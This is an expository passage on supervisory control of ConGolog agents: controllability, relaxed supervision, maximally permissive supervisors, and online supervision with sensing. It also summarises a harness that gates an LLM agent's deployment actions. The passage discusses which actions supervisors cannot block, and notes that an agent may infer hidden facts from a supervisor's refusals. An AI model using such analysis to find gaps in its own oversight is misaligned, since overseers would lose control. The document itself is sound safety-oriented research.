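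If the supervisor can block every action, Σ(δi & δs) is the most permissive way to enforce the specification. Any supervisor that enforces the specification can only let the agent complete runs that belong to both δi and δs. These are the complete runs of the intersection δi & δs, and search preserves them. The supervisor can enforce Σ(δi & δs) by computing next for each action the agent might perform and blocking those for which it is ⊥. As long as the two programs share at least one complete run, the agent can always finish.

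The 2012 paper illustrates this with the toy domain and a rule that an object may break at most once before the agent discards it. The published specification picks an object x, then permits any actions except break(x) and discard(x), then optionally one break(x) followed by more such actions, and finally discard(x). This specification is not situation-determined. If the first action is use(o1), the program may have picked either o1 or o2, since using o1 neither breaks nor discards o2. By the clause for πx, next is then ⊥ for every action, so the specification permits nothing.

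A fluent HasBroken(x, s), which becomes true when x first breaks and stays true, avoids the hidden choice.

```
δs  =  ( πa. ( ∀x. a = break(x) ⊃ ¬HasBroken(x) )?; a )∗
```

Since discarded objects never become available again, this expresses the same rule. The intersection δi & δs then has the complete runs of

```
[ πx. Available(x)?;
  ( nil | [ use(x); use(x)∗; ( nil | [ break(x); repair(x); use(x)∗ ] ) ] );
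  discard(x) ]∗
```

so the agent may use an object as often as it likes, with at most one break and repair along the way. (The program that De Giacomo and colleagues give for the result also lets an object break before its first use, which δi does not permit.) This intersection is non-blocking, so search has nothing to remove.

If the rule forbids repairs instead, the intersection reaches a dead end as soon as an object o breaks. Search prevents this by blocking break(o), so the agent uses objects and discards them before they break. This works only if the supervisor can stop an object from breaking.

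## What can a supervisor enforce when some actions cannot be blocked?

Suppose the rule still forbids repairs, but the supervisor can't stop objects from breaking. In symbols, Au(a, s) holds exactly when a is break(x) for some object x. An object may break after any use, and the agent program δi permits only a repair after a break, so the supervisor has to block every use. The agent can still pick objects and discard them unused, which obeys the rule and counts as finishing but accomplishes nothing useful.

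The supervisor may have to block a harmless action to prevent a harmful one that it couldn't block later. Whether it has to do this depends on controllability, a property that De Giacomo and colleagues adapted from Ramadge and Wonham.

### Controllable specifications

A specification δs is controllable with respect to the agent program δi in situation s if the following holds for every action sequence ā and every action u.

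```
if    ā ∈ GR(δs, s)   and   Au(u, do(ā, s))   and   āu ∈ GR(δi, s)
then  āu ∈ GR(δs, s)
```

If the specification can still finish any given run, and an action that the supervisor can't block may come next, then the specification must be able to finish after that action whenever the agent could. Banihashemi sums up the corresponding condition in control theory as "if something cannot be prevented, it must be legal".

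The babysitter's rule against mud passes this test on a dry day. It fails on a wet day because the rule can still finish after the child goes outside, but not after the child gets muddy. Controllability therefore depends on the agent and the situation as well as the specification.

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the test with an abstract example. All actions are always possible, and only U1 is uncontrollable.

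```
δi  =  A1 | ( A2; ( A3 | U1 ) )
δs  =  ( πa. ( a ≠ A1 ∧ a ≠ A3 ∧ a ≠ U1 )?; a )∗; ( A1 | A3 )
```

The specification requires the agent to end with A1 or A3 and never to perform U1. The agent has three complete runs, [A1], [A2, A3] and [A2, U1], and the specification accepts the first two. The specification is not controllable, because after A2 the agent may perform U1, which the supervisor cannot block. The supervisor can try to enforce only some of the acceptable runs, which gives four possibilities.

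| Runs to allow | Uncontrollable action that leads out of the set | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | yes |
| [A1] | none | yes |
| [A2, A3] | U1, after A2 | no |
| [A1] and [A2, A3] | U1, after A2 | no |

So the supervisor has to block A2, and only [A1] remains, even though the specification does not forbid A2 itself and the agent might well have done A3 next.

If the agent program is just A2; (A3 | U1), the only acceptable run is [A2, A3], which isn't controllable on its own, so the supervisor cannot allow any run.

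The 2012 definition differs from the one in control theory in a way that can matter. Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026), in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, give the standard version, which covers every uncontrollable event the system can generate. The 2012 version covers only those after which the agent can still finish. Suppose U1 leaves the agent stuck, as in

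```
A1 | ( A2; ( A3 | ( U1; False? ) ) )
```

Then [A2, U1] is not a good run of the agent, so the definition excludes it, and the set containing [A1] and [A2, A3] counts as controllable. A supervisor that relies on this allows A2, and U1 may follow. Banihashemi, writing about agents that sense, states the underlying assumption that the agent will not perform actions from which its program can't finish. This is reasonable for an agent that plans ahead, but much less so for faults and accidents, which happen whether or not the agent can finish afterwards. The problem disappears if the agent program is non-blocking, or if one replaces GR(δi, s) in the definition with RR(δi, s), the set of all partial runs.

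### Relaxing the specification

One response to an uncontrollable specification is to drop its demands on uncontrollable actions. De Giacomo and colleagues do this in two steps. They first replace every action α in the specification with

```
if Au(α) then true? else α
```

Wherever an action α is uncontrollable, a test replaces it, and since tests take no step, α disappears. The result is the projection, pj(δs, Au), which is then interleaved with a loop that permits any uncontrollable action at any time.

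```
rl(δs, Au)  =  pj(δs, Au)  ‖  ( πa. Au(a)?; a )∗
```

The agent runs under δi & rl(δs, Au). If the babysitter's rules are "no mud" and "put the toys away before you stop", relaxed supervision drops the rule about mud but still enforces the one about toys.

This often gives up more than necessary. For example, a surgical robot could be able to operate with or without the patient's consent, under a rule that consent must come first.

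```
δi  =  ( consent; operate ) | operate
δs  =  consent; operate
```

Consent is uncontrollable because it comes from the patient. The rule is still controllable, since a supervisor can easily enforce it by blocking the operation until the patient consents. Relaxation deletes consent from the rule, leaving `true?; operate`, so the robot may operate without consent. The requirement would have survived if the modeller had written a test on a fluent that records consent, because projection does not change tests. De Giacomo and colleagues note that relaxing a controllable specification can change the result, but the inclusion they print for this case is reversed.

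They also state that relaxation never removes a complete run that agent and specification share. This is true if we think of relaxation as an operation on sets of sequences, but the program construction doesn't always achieve it. Take

```
( u; a; b ) | ( a; c )
```

as both agent program and specification, with only u uncontrollable. The program is situation-determined, because the first action reveals the branch. Projection deletes u, which leaves (true?; a; b) | (a; c), and now a could belong to either branch. The function next returns ⊥ for a, so the relaxed program can't perform a at all, and [u, a, b] is lost.

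The example with A1, A2, A3 and U1 shows a deeper difficulty. The relaxed specification still requires A1 or A3 at the end but allows any number of U1s before it. It passes the test for controllability because it could finish with A3 after [A2, U1]. But the agent has already finished at that point and can't perform A3, so the two programs can't finish together, even though each can finish separately.

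This example also contradicts the 2012 paper's proposition that a specification is controllable if relaxing it adds no complete runs. Here the shared complete runs are [A1] and [A2, A3] both before and after relaxation, yet the original specification is not controllable.

*A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata* (Keiren and Reniers, 2025) proves that, under the classical definition of controllability, testing the supervisor gives the same answer as testing its combination with the system it controls. However, the paper leaves out marked states, which record where a system may stop. When runs have to finish, it is safer to test sets of complete runs that the agent and specification share, because every beginning of such a run has an ending that both programs accept.

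### The largest controllable set

The stricter response is to keep the whole specification and remove further runs until the remainder is controllable. De Giacomo and colleagues introduce the construct set(E) to treat an arbitrary set E of action sequences as a program.

```
next(set(E), a, s)  =  set( { ā | aā ∈ E } )    if some sequence in E begins with a
                       ⊥                        otherwise
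Final(set(E), s)    ≡  ε ∈ E
```

For example, set({[A1], [A2, A3]}) can perform A1 or A2. After A2 it becomes set({[A3]}), and after A3 it becomes set({ε}), which may stop. The good runs of set(E) are exactly the beginnings of sequences in E. Banihashemi adds a check that each action is possible, which makes no difference if E contains only runs of the agent.

The construct is a mathematical device, since it also covers sets that no ordinary program produces. It does not settle whether the set in question can be computed.

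The maximally permissive supervisor, or MPS, is the union of all the controllable sets that agent and specification have in common.

```
mps(δi, δs, s)  =  set( ⋃ 𝓔 )
    where 𝓔 contains every E such that
          E ⊆ CR(δi & δs, s)   and   set(E) is controllable with respect to δi in s
```

This union is itself controllable, even though each set in it might rely on blocking some action that another set allows. To see why, let M be the union, and suppose the agent has performed a sequence ā that begins some run in M. Let u be any uncontrollable action that may come next and after which the agent could still finish.

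1. The run that ā begins belongs to at least one of the sets E in the collection, because M contains nothing else.
2. This E is controllable, so it also contains a run that begins with āu.
3. Everything in E is in M, so M contains a run that begins with āu.

So no uncontrollable action can lead out of M, as controllability requires. The argument also holds for infinitely many sets, and the sets themselves may be infinite.

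Existence follows because the collection of controllable sets is never empty. It always contains the empty set, which is controllable since it has no runs that an uncontrollable action could lead out of. Uniqueness follows because a collection has only one union. De Giacomo and colleagues use only the empty set in their proof, which establishes existence. Banihashemi, in proving the corresponding theorem for agents that sense, adds that uniqueness holds because there is a single largest element.

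The MPS is also maximal in the following sense. If E is any set of complete runs common to agent and specification, and set(E) is controllable, then the MPS allows every run in E. This holds by construction, since E is one of the sets in the union. (The theorem as printed compares the MPS with every controllable specification program, which is more than the proof supports, because a program can pass the test while the runs it shares with the agent do not.)

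By contrast, the intersection of two enforceable specifications may not be enforceable. Suppose a guard robot starts its shift, and then an alarm that nobody can prevent may sound. If it sounds, the robot leaves by the left or the right door; otherwise, it ends its shift. A supervisor can enforce either "after an alarm, leave by the left door" or "after an alarm, leave by the right door" on its own. With both rules in force, the robot has no acceptable way to finish once the alarm has sounded, so the supervisor has to prevent the shift from starting. If two departments write rules for the same agent, someone therefore has to check the rules together, even if each is enforceable on its own.

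### One object, three uses

The differences are easy to count in the toy domain, where an agent uses, repairs and discards objects. The rule allows an object to break at most once before the agent discards it, and only break(x) is uncontrollable. The count here covers complete runs in which the agent handles a single object and uses it exactly three times.

| The object breaks after | Agent program | Specification | MPS | Relaxed supervision |
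|---|---|---|---|---|
| no use | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| use 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| use 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| use 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| uses 1 and 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| uses 1 and 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| uses 2 and 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| uses 1, 2 and 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Number of runs** | **8** | **4** | **2** | **8** |

The agent program permits a break, followed by a repair, after each of the three uses, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible runs. The specification allows only the run with no break and the three runs with exactly one.

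Suppose the object breaks after use 1 and the agent repairs it. The specification allows another use, but the object could then break a second time, and the supervisor couldn't prevent that. The supervisor therefore has to block every use after a repair, and the agent must discard the object immediately. So in a run with three uses, the object either never breaks or breaks after use 3.

Relaxed supervision allows all eight runs, because the specification restricts only breaks and relaxation drops those restrictions. De Giacomo and colleagues describe relaxed supervision as completely ineffective in this case.

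For n uses, with n at least 1, the agent program has 2ⁿ runs, of which the specification accepts n + 1 and the MPS allows 2. At ten uses, these counts are 1,024, 11 and 2. As n grows, the supervisor can allow a smaller share of the acceptable runs, even though it only ever blocks one type of action.

With any number of objects and uses, the MPS has the complete runs of

```
[ πx. Available(x)?;
  ( nil | [ use(x); use(x)∗; ( nil | [ break(x); repair(x) ] ) ] );
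  discard(x) ]∗
```

These runs form a controllable set. The agent program permits a break only immediately after a use, and in these runs every use comes before any break of the same object, so a break never leads out of the set. It is also the largest such set, because in any other run that the specification accepts, some object is used after its repair, and a second break may then follow.

De Giacomo and colleagues' printed formula again lets an object break before its first use, but this doesn't affect the counts for three uses.

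The figure of 2 also depends on the agent being free to stop early. The MPS includes [use, break, repair, discard], which isn't in the table because it has only one use. If the agent program instead required exactly three uses before discarding the object, a break after use 1 would force the agent to use the object again and risk a second break. The supervisor could prevent this only by blocking use 1, which would leave the agent unable to do anything, so the MPS for the same rule would be empty.

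### When little or nothing remains

The theorem that a maximally permissive supervisor (MPS) always exists does not guarantee that the MPS permits any runs, because the empty set counts as a supervisor. Control theorists normally exclude that case. Liu and colleagues, for example, conclude that a supervisor exists only if the largest controllable set contains at least one run.

An empty MPS is different from one that contains only the empty run, ε. Suppose the agent program is (A2; (A3 | U1))∗ and the rule is never to perform U1. The supervisor has to block A2, but the program and the rule both allow the agent to finish without doing anything, so the MPS is set({ε}). If the program is instead A2; (A3 | U1), the agent is not allowed to finish before acting, so the MPS is set(∅). This MPS is stuck from the start, which makes it an exception to Banihashemi's description of the MPS as always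 non-blocking.

In practice, what an empty MPS means depends on who moves first. In A2; (A3 | U1) the first action is controllable. The supervisor can block A2, the task remains undone, and no violation occurs. Compare this with

```
A1 | U1
```

under the same specification. The MPS is again empty, because U1 may come before anything else. But if the supervisor reacts by blocking everything it can, it blocks A1, which was the only acceptable option, and U1 is now the only action that can happen. Allowing A1 would at least have left a chance of an acceptable run. The definition of a supervised system that Liu and colleagues use makes the general point formally. Such a system always contains the empty run, plus every event that can follow and that the supervisor doesn't disable, so no supervisor can reduce it to the empty set.

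A supervisor can sometimes prevent a violation even when the first action is uncontrollable. In U2; A2; (A3 | U1), where U2 is also uncontrollable but harmless, the MPS is empty too, yet the supervisor can let U2 happen and then block A2. A violation is unpreventable only if some sequence of entirely uncontrollable actions leads to it from the start. An empty MPS can mean either that a violation is unpreventable or that the supervisor can keep the agent safe but can't let it finish, and somebody deploying an agent would want to know which.

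Even a non-empty MPS may not ensure that the agent can reach its goal. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that has to reach a goal without entering a danger zone, where an uncontrollable disturbance d may push it off course. Three paths to the goal are acceptable: acb, adf and bcf. After a and c, the disturbance would push the robot into the danger zone, so the supervisor excludes acb. After a alone, the disturbance pushes the robot somewhere harmless, from which f leads to the goal, so adf remains allowed. The resulting supervisor lets the robot perform a and then disables c and e, the only controllable events available there. The robot then reaches the goal only if the disturbance occurs. Controllability requires that an acceptable way to finish exists, but not that the agent can bring it about.

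*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) studies a more practical case. The agent is a large language model that prepares a software patch, has it tested and scanned, asks a human for approval and deploys it. A supervisor between the model and its tools allows or refuses each action the model proposes, but it can't refuse test results, human decisions or incidents. An incident starts a freeze, during which no release may go live.

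In the original design, a rollout completes by itself once it has started. If an incident occurs after the start, the release goes live during the freeze, and the supervisor has no further step to refuse. A safe supervisor can therefore never allow a rollout to start. If the supervisor could block the human's approval, it could keep the system safe and ensure that every run can finish, but it would never deploy anything. When approval is uncontrollable, as it should be, the human may approve a release that the agent can never deploy. Refusing every rollout would still keep the system safe, but an approved task could never end, so no supervisor can meet both requirements.

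Gu and Zhu solved this by changing the agent's options instead of the rule. They split the rollout into two phases, with a separate publishing step that the supervisor can block during a freeze. The new model has 32 reachable states, and the supervisor has to exclude only the two that violate the rule.

The same fix works for the rule against repairs. The precondition axioms already allow the agent to discard a broken object, and only the agent program prevents it. If the program allowed it too, the supervisor could allow every use and block only the repairs.

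## How do the agent's knowledge and sensing change what is allowed?

So far, the axioms and the past actions have always determined whether an object was broken or the garden was wet. But agents often have to act without knowing such things. Banihashemi gives the example of a travel agent that can only find out whether a flight has free seats by asking the airline. Until then, its axioms allow both worlds with a free seat and worlds without one. The 2012 definition gives each of these worlds its own maximally permissive supervisor (MPS), and one MPS may allow a next action that another forbids.

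That definition applies to offline execution, where the agent uses one fixed body of knowledge for the whole run. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes how the original Golog and ConGolog also worked offline, searching a whole program for a complete execution, while IndiGolog chooses one action at a time. In 2016, Banihashemi and colleagues extended supervision to online execution, where the agent decides each step based on what it knows at that point.

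### What the agent knows after each action

An online agent has a program and a basic action theory D, which may be incomplete. After the action sequence ā, the agent's knowledge K(ā) consists of D, the axioms that define ConGolog, and the statement that every action in ā was possible when it occurred. Let δ be the program that remains after ā. The options are as follows.

```
Ordinary action a, leaving δ′
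    if K(ā) entails             Trans(δ, do(ā, S0), δ′, do(āa, S0))
Exogenous action a, leaving δ′
    if K(ā) is consistent with  Trans(δ, do(ā, S0), δ′, do(āa, S0))
Stopping
    if K(ā) entails             Final(δ, do(ā, S0))
```

The agent performs ordinary actions itself, so it has to know that each one is possible and which program remains afterwards. Exogenous actions, such as a customer's request or a sensor reading, come from outside and can happen whether or not the agent expects them. The model therefore includes every exogenous action that the agent can't rule out.

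The agent therefore learns only from exogenous actions. Before performing an ordinary action, it already knows that the action is possible, so recording this afterwards adds nothing to its knowledge.

These rules can leave an agent stuck where the offline definitions find no problem. Suppose a cleaning robot has the program

```
while Dusty do vacuum
```

and doesn't know whether the floor is dusty. If the floor is dusty, the program permits only vacuuming, and if it is clean, the program permits only stopping. Offline, there is a complete run in either case. Online, the robot can do neither, because it would have to know that the floor is dusty in order to vacuum and that the floor is clean in order to stop.

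The robot needs to sense the floor first. Banihashemi and colleagues model sensing as an ordinary action that queries a sensor, followed by an exogenous action that reports the result.

```
SenseP  =  QryIfP; ( repValP(1) | repValP(0) )

Poss(repValP(x), s)  ≡  ( P(s) ∧ x = 1 ) ∨ ( ¬P(s) ∧ x = 0 )
```

The query is always possible. The report doesn't change the world, and it gives the agent information only through its precondition. When repValP(1) occurs, the agent learns that repValP(1) was possible, and the precondition axiom then implies P. If the query doesn't affect P, regression also implies that P was true before the query. If SenseDusty runs before its loop, the cleaning robot always knows whether to vacuum or stop.

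Since reports are actions, the action sequence contains every sensor reading, and nobody has to store them separately. Other outside events can inform the agent in the same way. For example, if a smoke alarm can sound only when there is smoke, an agent that hears it knows there is smoke.

The scheme assumes that sensors are never wrong. If the modeller writes the precondition so that a faulty sensor may report 1 whether or not P holds, a report of 1 no longer implies anything about P.

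### Knowing what remains of the program

Supervision requires a situation-determined program, one where the actions so far fix what remains. For an online agent this isn't enough. Take

```
( P?; e; b )  |  ( ¬P?; e; c )
```

where e is an exogenous action that is always possible and the agent doesn't know whether P holds. The program is situation-determined, but after e, what remains is b in some worlds and c in others. Both are consistent with the agent's knowledge, so the same action sequence, [e], leads to two different configurations. (A configuration is a remaining program together with the actions so far.)

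Banihashemi and colleagues call an agent online situation-determined if every action sequence that it can perform online leads to exactly one configuration. They prove that two conditions together are sufficient:

1. The agent knows that its program is situation-determined.
2. Whenever an exogenous action may occur, the agent would know afterwards which program remains.

For an ordinary action, the agent already knows before it acts which program will remain, and the first condition rules out any other. For an exogenous action, suppose that δ1 might remain in one world and δ2 in another. By the second condition, some program δ′ remains in every world where the action was possible. So δ1 and δ′ both remain in the first world, and by the first condition they are the same program. The same argument applies to δ2 and δ′ in the second world, so δ1 and δ2 are identical.

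The second condition is stricter than it needs to be. Take the program P?; e, again with P unknown and e exogenous. Only nil can remain after e, so the agent is online situation-determined. But K([e]) records only that e was possible, so the agent can't conclude that P holds or that the program could have taken this step. Agents learn from the preconditions of exogenous actions, not from tests in the program, so a modeller who wants e to reveal P must put P in the precondition of e.

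The definitions of partial, good and complete runs carry over to online agents, with the online rules in place of Trans and Final. The specification has to be online situation-determined too, because the supervisor must know what remains of both programs.

### Controllability when some facts are unknown

In the online version of controllability, GR stands for a program's good online runs, given the knowledge in D. A specification δs is online controllable with respect to the agent program δi if the following holds for every action sequence ā and every action u.

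```
if    ā ∈ GR(δs),   K(ā) does not entail ¬Au(u, do(ā, S0)),   and   āu ∈ GR(δi)
then  āu ∈ GR(δs)
```

Under the offline definition, u is uncontrollable if the supervisor cannot block it. The online definition also covers any u that the supervisor might be unable to block, given what is known, so an action counts as uncontrollable until K(ā) implies that it is controllable. Banihashemi and colleagues chose this definition so that the specification is controllable in every world compatible with the agent's knowledge.

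Suppose a babysitter can keep a child out of a wet garden only if the garden door is locked, and nobody knows whether it is. Going into the garden then counts as uncontrollable, so the babysitter has to keep the child out of the hall that leads to the door. If a check shows the door is locked, the child may play in the hall.

The online MPS is defined like the offline one, but with online runs and online controllability. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that it too always exists, is unique and is maximally permissive. The offline argument for unions still works because K(ā) depends only on ā. If two sets both contain runs that begin with ā, the same uncontrollable actions may follow ā in both.

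The agent now has a single supervisor, rather than one per possible world, and the supervisor's decisions can depend on sensor reports. Banihashemi and colleagues compare this to the difference between an ordinary plan and a conditional plan, which has separate branches for different sensing results.

### An agent that is stuck without a supervisor

Both 2016 papers illustrate the online MPS with the following program, in which W stands for an action that they call D.

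```
δi  =  ( P?;  ( ( A; (C | U) )  |  ( B; W ) ) )
     | ( ¬P?; ( ( A; W )  |  ( B; (C | U) ) ) )
```

All actions are ordinary and always possible, only U is uncontrollable, and the specification forbids U. If P is true, U may follow A, so the offline MPS allows only [B, W]. If P is false, U may follow B, so the offline MPS allows only [A, W].

Now suppose the agent doesn't know P. Banihashemi and colleagues argue that a correct supervisor should then allow neither A nor B. They give the online MPS as set({ε}), which would let the agent finish without doing anything.

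Under the paper's definitions, however, this agent cannot move even without a supervisor. To perform A online, it must know which program remains afterwards, which is C | U if P is true and W if P is false. The same problem arises for B. The agent can't stop either, since the program requires two actions whether or not P holds. It therefore has no complete online runs. The MPS contains only complete runs, so the correct result is set(∅), the supervisor that permits no run.

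If SenseP comes before the program, the agent can act, and Banihashemi and colleagues' published result is correct. The supervisor allows B and then W if SenseP reports that P is true, or A and then W if it reports that P is false.

### Two lifts, one of them faulty

In a better example, the agent can act without knowing P, and the only obstacle is the specification. Suppose a delivery robot can take the east lift (A) or the west lift (B), and then arrives (C) unless the lift jams. Exactly one lift is faulty, and P means that the east lift is the faulty one. U and V are jams in the east and west lifts, respectively.

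```
δi  =  ( A; (C | U) )  |  ( B; (C | V) )

Poss(U, s)  ≡  P(s)
Poss(V, s)  ≡  ¬P(s)
```

Jams are exogenous and uncontrollable, and the specification forbids both. No action changes P.

After A, the program C | U remains in every world, so the robot knows what it would have left to do. Each world has a safe lift, since the offline MPS is set({[B, C]}) if P is true and set({[A, C]}) if P is false. But if nobody knows whether P is true, a jam could follow either choice. Neither [A, C] nor [B, C] is then online controllable, so the online MPS is set(∅) and the robot should not start.

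Next, give the robot the option of finding out which lift is faulty.

```
δi | ( SenseP; δi )
```

The supervisor can't block the sensor's reports, but it can use them.

| Actions so far | Actions that may come next | Actions the supervisor allows |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B or QryIfP | QryIfP |
| QryIfP | repValP(1) or repValP(0) | both |
| QryIfP, repValP(1) | A or B | B |
| QryIfP, repValP(0) | A or B | A |

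Six complete runs of this program avoid a jam, and the MPS keeps the two that start with the query and then use the working lift. The supervisor can't order the robot to check the lifts, but it blocks both A and B at the start, so the query is the only action left.

This depends on what else the agent program permits. If the robot could also stop at the start, it might do that instead of checking. If its program contained no query, the supervisor couldn't add one.

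Oddly, a supervisor may also have to block sensing. Suppose there is only one lift, P means that it is faulty, and the program is

```
SenseP; A; (C | U)
```

If the report is 0, the robot can safely take the lift. If it is 1, the program still requires A, and a jam may follow. The supervisor can't prevent this report, and the program then has no safe way to finish. The MPS therefore excludes the query too, so the robot never learns that the lift works, even when it does. Letting the agent program stop after a report, as in `SenseP; (nil | (A; (C | U)))`, solves this. The supervisor can then allow the query and block the lift only if the report is 1.

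The modeller should also make an uncontrollable action exogenous unless the agent decides whether to perform it. If the jams in the two-lift example were ordinary actions, the online rules would permit a jam only if the robot knew that the jam was possible. While the robot doesn't know whether P holds, neither jam would appear in any online run, so the MPS would allow both lifts, even though a real jam can happen without the robot knowing that it is possible.

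### Planning a trip

Banihashemi's main example is a program that books travel. It queries any number of hotels and airlines and selects any number of those that have a room or seat available. If it has selected anything, it shows the client the whole selection, waits for the client to choose, and books that choice. Otherwise, it reports failure. The hotels' and airlines' replies and the client's choice are exogenous, and the supervisor can't block them.

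One client gives the planner two rules. It must propose a hotel unless every hotel other than hotel X is full, and it must never book hotel X. Letting the planner do anything except book hotel X does not work, although it would be the simplest way to follow the second rule. Working backwards from the booking shows why.

1. Once the client has chosen hotel X, the program permits only the booking. If the supervisor blocks it, the planner can't finish.
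2. The supervisor can't block the client's choice.
3. Once the planner has selected hotel X, it has no way to withdraw the selection, and it can finish only by showing the selection to the client.
4. The supervisor therefore has to block the selection of hotel X.

The planner may still query hotel X, because it doesn't have to select a hotel that has a free room.

Suppose the only hotels besides X are Y and Z, and there are no airlines. If Y has a room, the planner may select it immediately or ask Z as well, but it can't finish until it has selected at least one of them. If Y is full, the planner must ask Z. It may report failure only if both are full, and then it must do so even if X has a room.

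Banihashemi describes the resulting MPS by inserting a test into the program, after the selection and before the planner shows anything to the client. The test requires that the planner has not selected hotel X, and that it has either proposed a hotel or found all the others full. As printed, the test is too strict. The planner proposes a hotel by showing it to the client, so it hasn't proposed one when the test runs, and the test passes only if all the other hotels are full. The second condition should require that the planner has either *selected* a hotel or found all the others full.

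A second client has a budget. If the planner proposes a hotel and some flights, at least one of the flights must be cheap enough to keep the total within the budget. (Read literally, the printed formula also forbids proposing a hotel without any flights, since a condition on every proposed flight holds trivially if there are none. This doesn't match Banihashemi's description of the result.)

Here, what the supervisor allows depends on when the planner learns something. Say the budget is $1,000, the planner has selected a flight for $700, and a hotel offers a room for $400. An airline the planner hasn't asked yet may have a flight for $550, which would bring the total down from $1,100 to $950. If that flight exists, the offline MPS lets the planner select the hotel first and ask the airline later. The online MPS blocks the hotel until the planner knows of a flight that keeps the total within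 budget. If the planner then selects the hotel, it also has to select such a flight before it shows the client anything.

### Why there is still a single best supervisor

In control theory, a supervisor that can't see every event generally has no best version. Bushkov, Yevtushenko and Villa (2009), in *Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation*, give a small example with two actions, which is easy to adapt. Let the agent program be

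```
( nil | a ); ( nil | b )
```

so that the agent may perform a, b, both in that order, or neither. The supervisor can block both actions but sees only b, and the specification forbids performing both.

The supervisor sees nothing until b occurs, so it can't change its decision after a. If it always blocks b, the agent's possible runs are ε and [a]. If it always blocks a, they are ε and [b]. If it blocks neither, the agent may perform a without being seen and then b, which breaks the rule. Each of the first two supervisors allows a run that the other excludes, but allowing both runs would mean blocking neither action. A supervisor that could see a would allow all three acceptable runs by blocking b only after a.

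Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, explain why unions fail here. The standard test for whether a supervisor with limited sight can enforce a set of runs compares only sequences in the set that look the same to the supervisor. The set containing ε and [b] passes because a never occurs in it. In the union with [a], the supervisor would have to allow b after ε but block it after [a], although the two look identical.

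Cai and colleagues restore a largest set by testing every candidate against the same fixed collection of sequences. If this collection contains the three acceptable runs, the largest set that passes contains ε and [a]. The supervisor then always blocks b, even though it could safely allow b by blocking a instead. So the largest set is unique, but it may exclude runs that another supervisor could permit.

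The difficulty also arises for supervisors that force events to happen instead of blocking others. There is a unique most permissive supervisor of this kind if every event can be observed. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, show that this does not hold in general when some events are unobservable. They give an example with two supervisors, each of which allows behavior that the other does not.

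Online agent supervision avoids the problem because the supervisor sees every action, including exogenous ones. It can always tell two different action sequences apart, so its decision after one never has to match its decision after the other. As Banihashemi points out, the missing information concerns the initial situation.

We can also think of the unknown initial situation as a first action that nobody can observe or block. Bushkov and colleagues identify this exception for finite automata, where a largest supervisor exists if the specification is enforceable and every unobservable action is also uncontrollable. In the two-lift example, the choice of which lift is faulty is such an action. The problem with a and b arises because a is unobservable but can be blocked.

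### When agent and supervisor know different things

These definitions use only one K(ā), which describes both the agent and the supervisor. Banihashemi lists relaxing this assumption as future work.

Suppose the robot has a sensor that detects which lift works, but the supervisor doesn't see the readings. The supervisor has to block both lifts because it can't tell which one is safe, even though the robot can. If the robot can also perform a controllable action that the supervisor doesn't see, the conflict between a and b can arise again, and there may be no best supervisor.

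Alternatively, suppose the supervisor knows that the east lift is faulty and the robot doesn't. It could then block A and allow B, whereas the online MPS has to block both. But if the robot knows the rule, it can infer from the refusal that the east lift is faulty. K(ā) doesn't include this new knowledge, because a refusal isn't an action and doesn't appear in ā. The omission can matter because an online agent may be able to continue only once it knows some fact, like the robot that had to know whether the floor was dusty.

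Control theorists have studied what a supervisor's decisions reveal to an intruder, rather than to the agent itself. In Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, an intruder sees some of a system's events and tries to work out whether the system is in a secret state. The supervisor must keep the intruder from finding out, and may not see the same events as the intruder. For an intruder who knows the supervisor's whole policy in advance, the general problem has been open for almost 20 years. Cui and colleagues solve a version in which the intruder learns each decision only when the supervisor issues it. Even then, the supervisor must track both the system's state and what the intruder may have concluded.

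Finally, the agent and supervisor may share a false belief. If D wrongly implies that the east lift works, a jam is inconsistent with K(ā), so it doesn't occur in any online run and the supervisor allows the robot to take the lift. If the lift then jams, the robot's knowledge becomes contradictory and entails every statement, including that any action is controllable.

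## Can the supervisor decide one action at a time?

The definition of the maximally permissive supervisor (MPS) identifies the right set of runs but gives no way to find it. Applying the definition directly would mean forming every set of complete runs that the agent and specification share, testing each set for controllability, and combining those that pass. If an object may break at most once, there are 11 acceptable runs in which the agent uses a single object exactly ten times, and those runs alone have 2¹¹ = 2,048 subsets. With infinitely many objects there are uncountably many sets, so no procedure can go through them one by one.

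De Giacomo and colleagues accept this and call the set(E) construct "mostly of theoretical interest". They propose deciding on each action when the agent is about to perform it, instead of computing the MPS in advance. The supervisor then only has to track the current situation and what remains of the two programs.

### The supervision operator

The operator &Au runs the agent and the specification together, step by step, like the ordinary intersection δi & δs. It also tests for actions that the supervisor can block.

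```
next(δi &Au δs, a, s)  =  next(δi, a, s) &Au next(δs, a, s)
                             if neither is ⊥, and
                             if a is controllable in s, then
                                for every uncontrollable sequence ū after a:
                                   if aū ∈ GR(δi, s) then aū ∈ GR(δs, s)
                          ⊥  otherwise

Final(δi &Au δs, s)    ≡  Final(δi, s) ∧ Final(δs, s)
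```

A sequence ū is uncontrollable if the supervisor cannot block any of its actions at the point where they occur. The empty sequence counts as uncontrollable, so the test also covers the action a on its own.

Once the agent has performed a, the supervisor may be unable to intervene until the next controllable action, so it must consider everything that could happen in between before allowing a. It does not test uncontrollable actions separately, because it cannot prevent them.

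In the earlier example, the agent is A1 | (A2; (A3 | U1)), and the specification requires A1 or A3 at the end and forbids U1. The agent can finish after [A2, U1] but the specification can't, so the operator blocks A2. The operator allows A1, and [A1] is the only complete run, as in the MPS. If an object may break at most once, the operator and the MPS also agree, and both block any further use after a repair.

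If a run starts with an uncontrollable action, no test precedes it. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore assume that both programs start with the same controllable action, and add a dummy one if they don't. Under the same specification, the agent A1 | U1 becomes start; (A1 | U1). The test on start fails because U1 may follow, so nothing remains, which agrees with the empty MPS. Adding the action is mathematically harmless, but in practice it assumes that somebody can still decide not to start the agent, so it doesn't help with an agent that is already running.

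The central claim about the operator is that it has exactly the complete runs that the MPS allows.

```
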